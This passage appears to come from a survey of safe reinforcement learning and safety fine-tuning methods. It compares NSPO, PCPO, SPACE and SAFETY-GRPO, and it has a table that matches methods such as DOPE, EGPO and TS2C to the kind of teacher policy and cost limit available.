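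*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the KL penalty for this reason. Its method, NSPO, protects general abilities by projecting the safety gradient onto directions that leave the model's internal processing of ordinary text unchanged. Unlike the projection in PCPO and SPACE, this one does not enforce a cost limit. SAFETY-GRPO, from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, is closer to PCPO and SPACE because it does enforce a cost limit. The accuracy gains reported in that paper belong to a different algorithm, so they are not evidence that SAFETY-GRPO makes models safer.

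### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on how the teacher's cost compares with the new limit, because the methods with the strongest guarantees need a safe teacher. It then depends mainly on the teacher's skill and on whether violations during training would do real harm.

| What the user has | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A policy well within the limit, in a small problem | DOPE | many early episodes repeat the safe policy |
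| A cautious policy and an environment that is easy to model | SOOPER | relies on the learned model |
| A simulator that reproduces the safety costs | SaGui | the guide acts only after a first cost |
| A skilled policy that ignores the limit | Safety Correction from Baseline | many violations during training |
| A skilled, safe expert who can take over | EGPO | the student may still need the expert afterwards |
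| A safe but less skilled teacher who can take over | TS2C | needs good estimates of future reward |
| Recorded data that includes costs | Marvel | cost can rise sharply at first |
| A reliable test of whether an action is safe | a safety filter | usually has to stay in place after training |
| A poor or unsafe policy with known action probabilities | SPACE | some violations during training |
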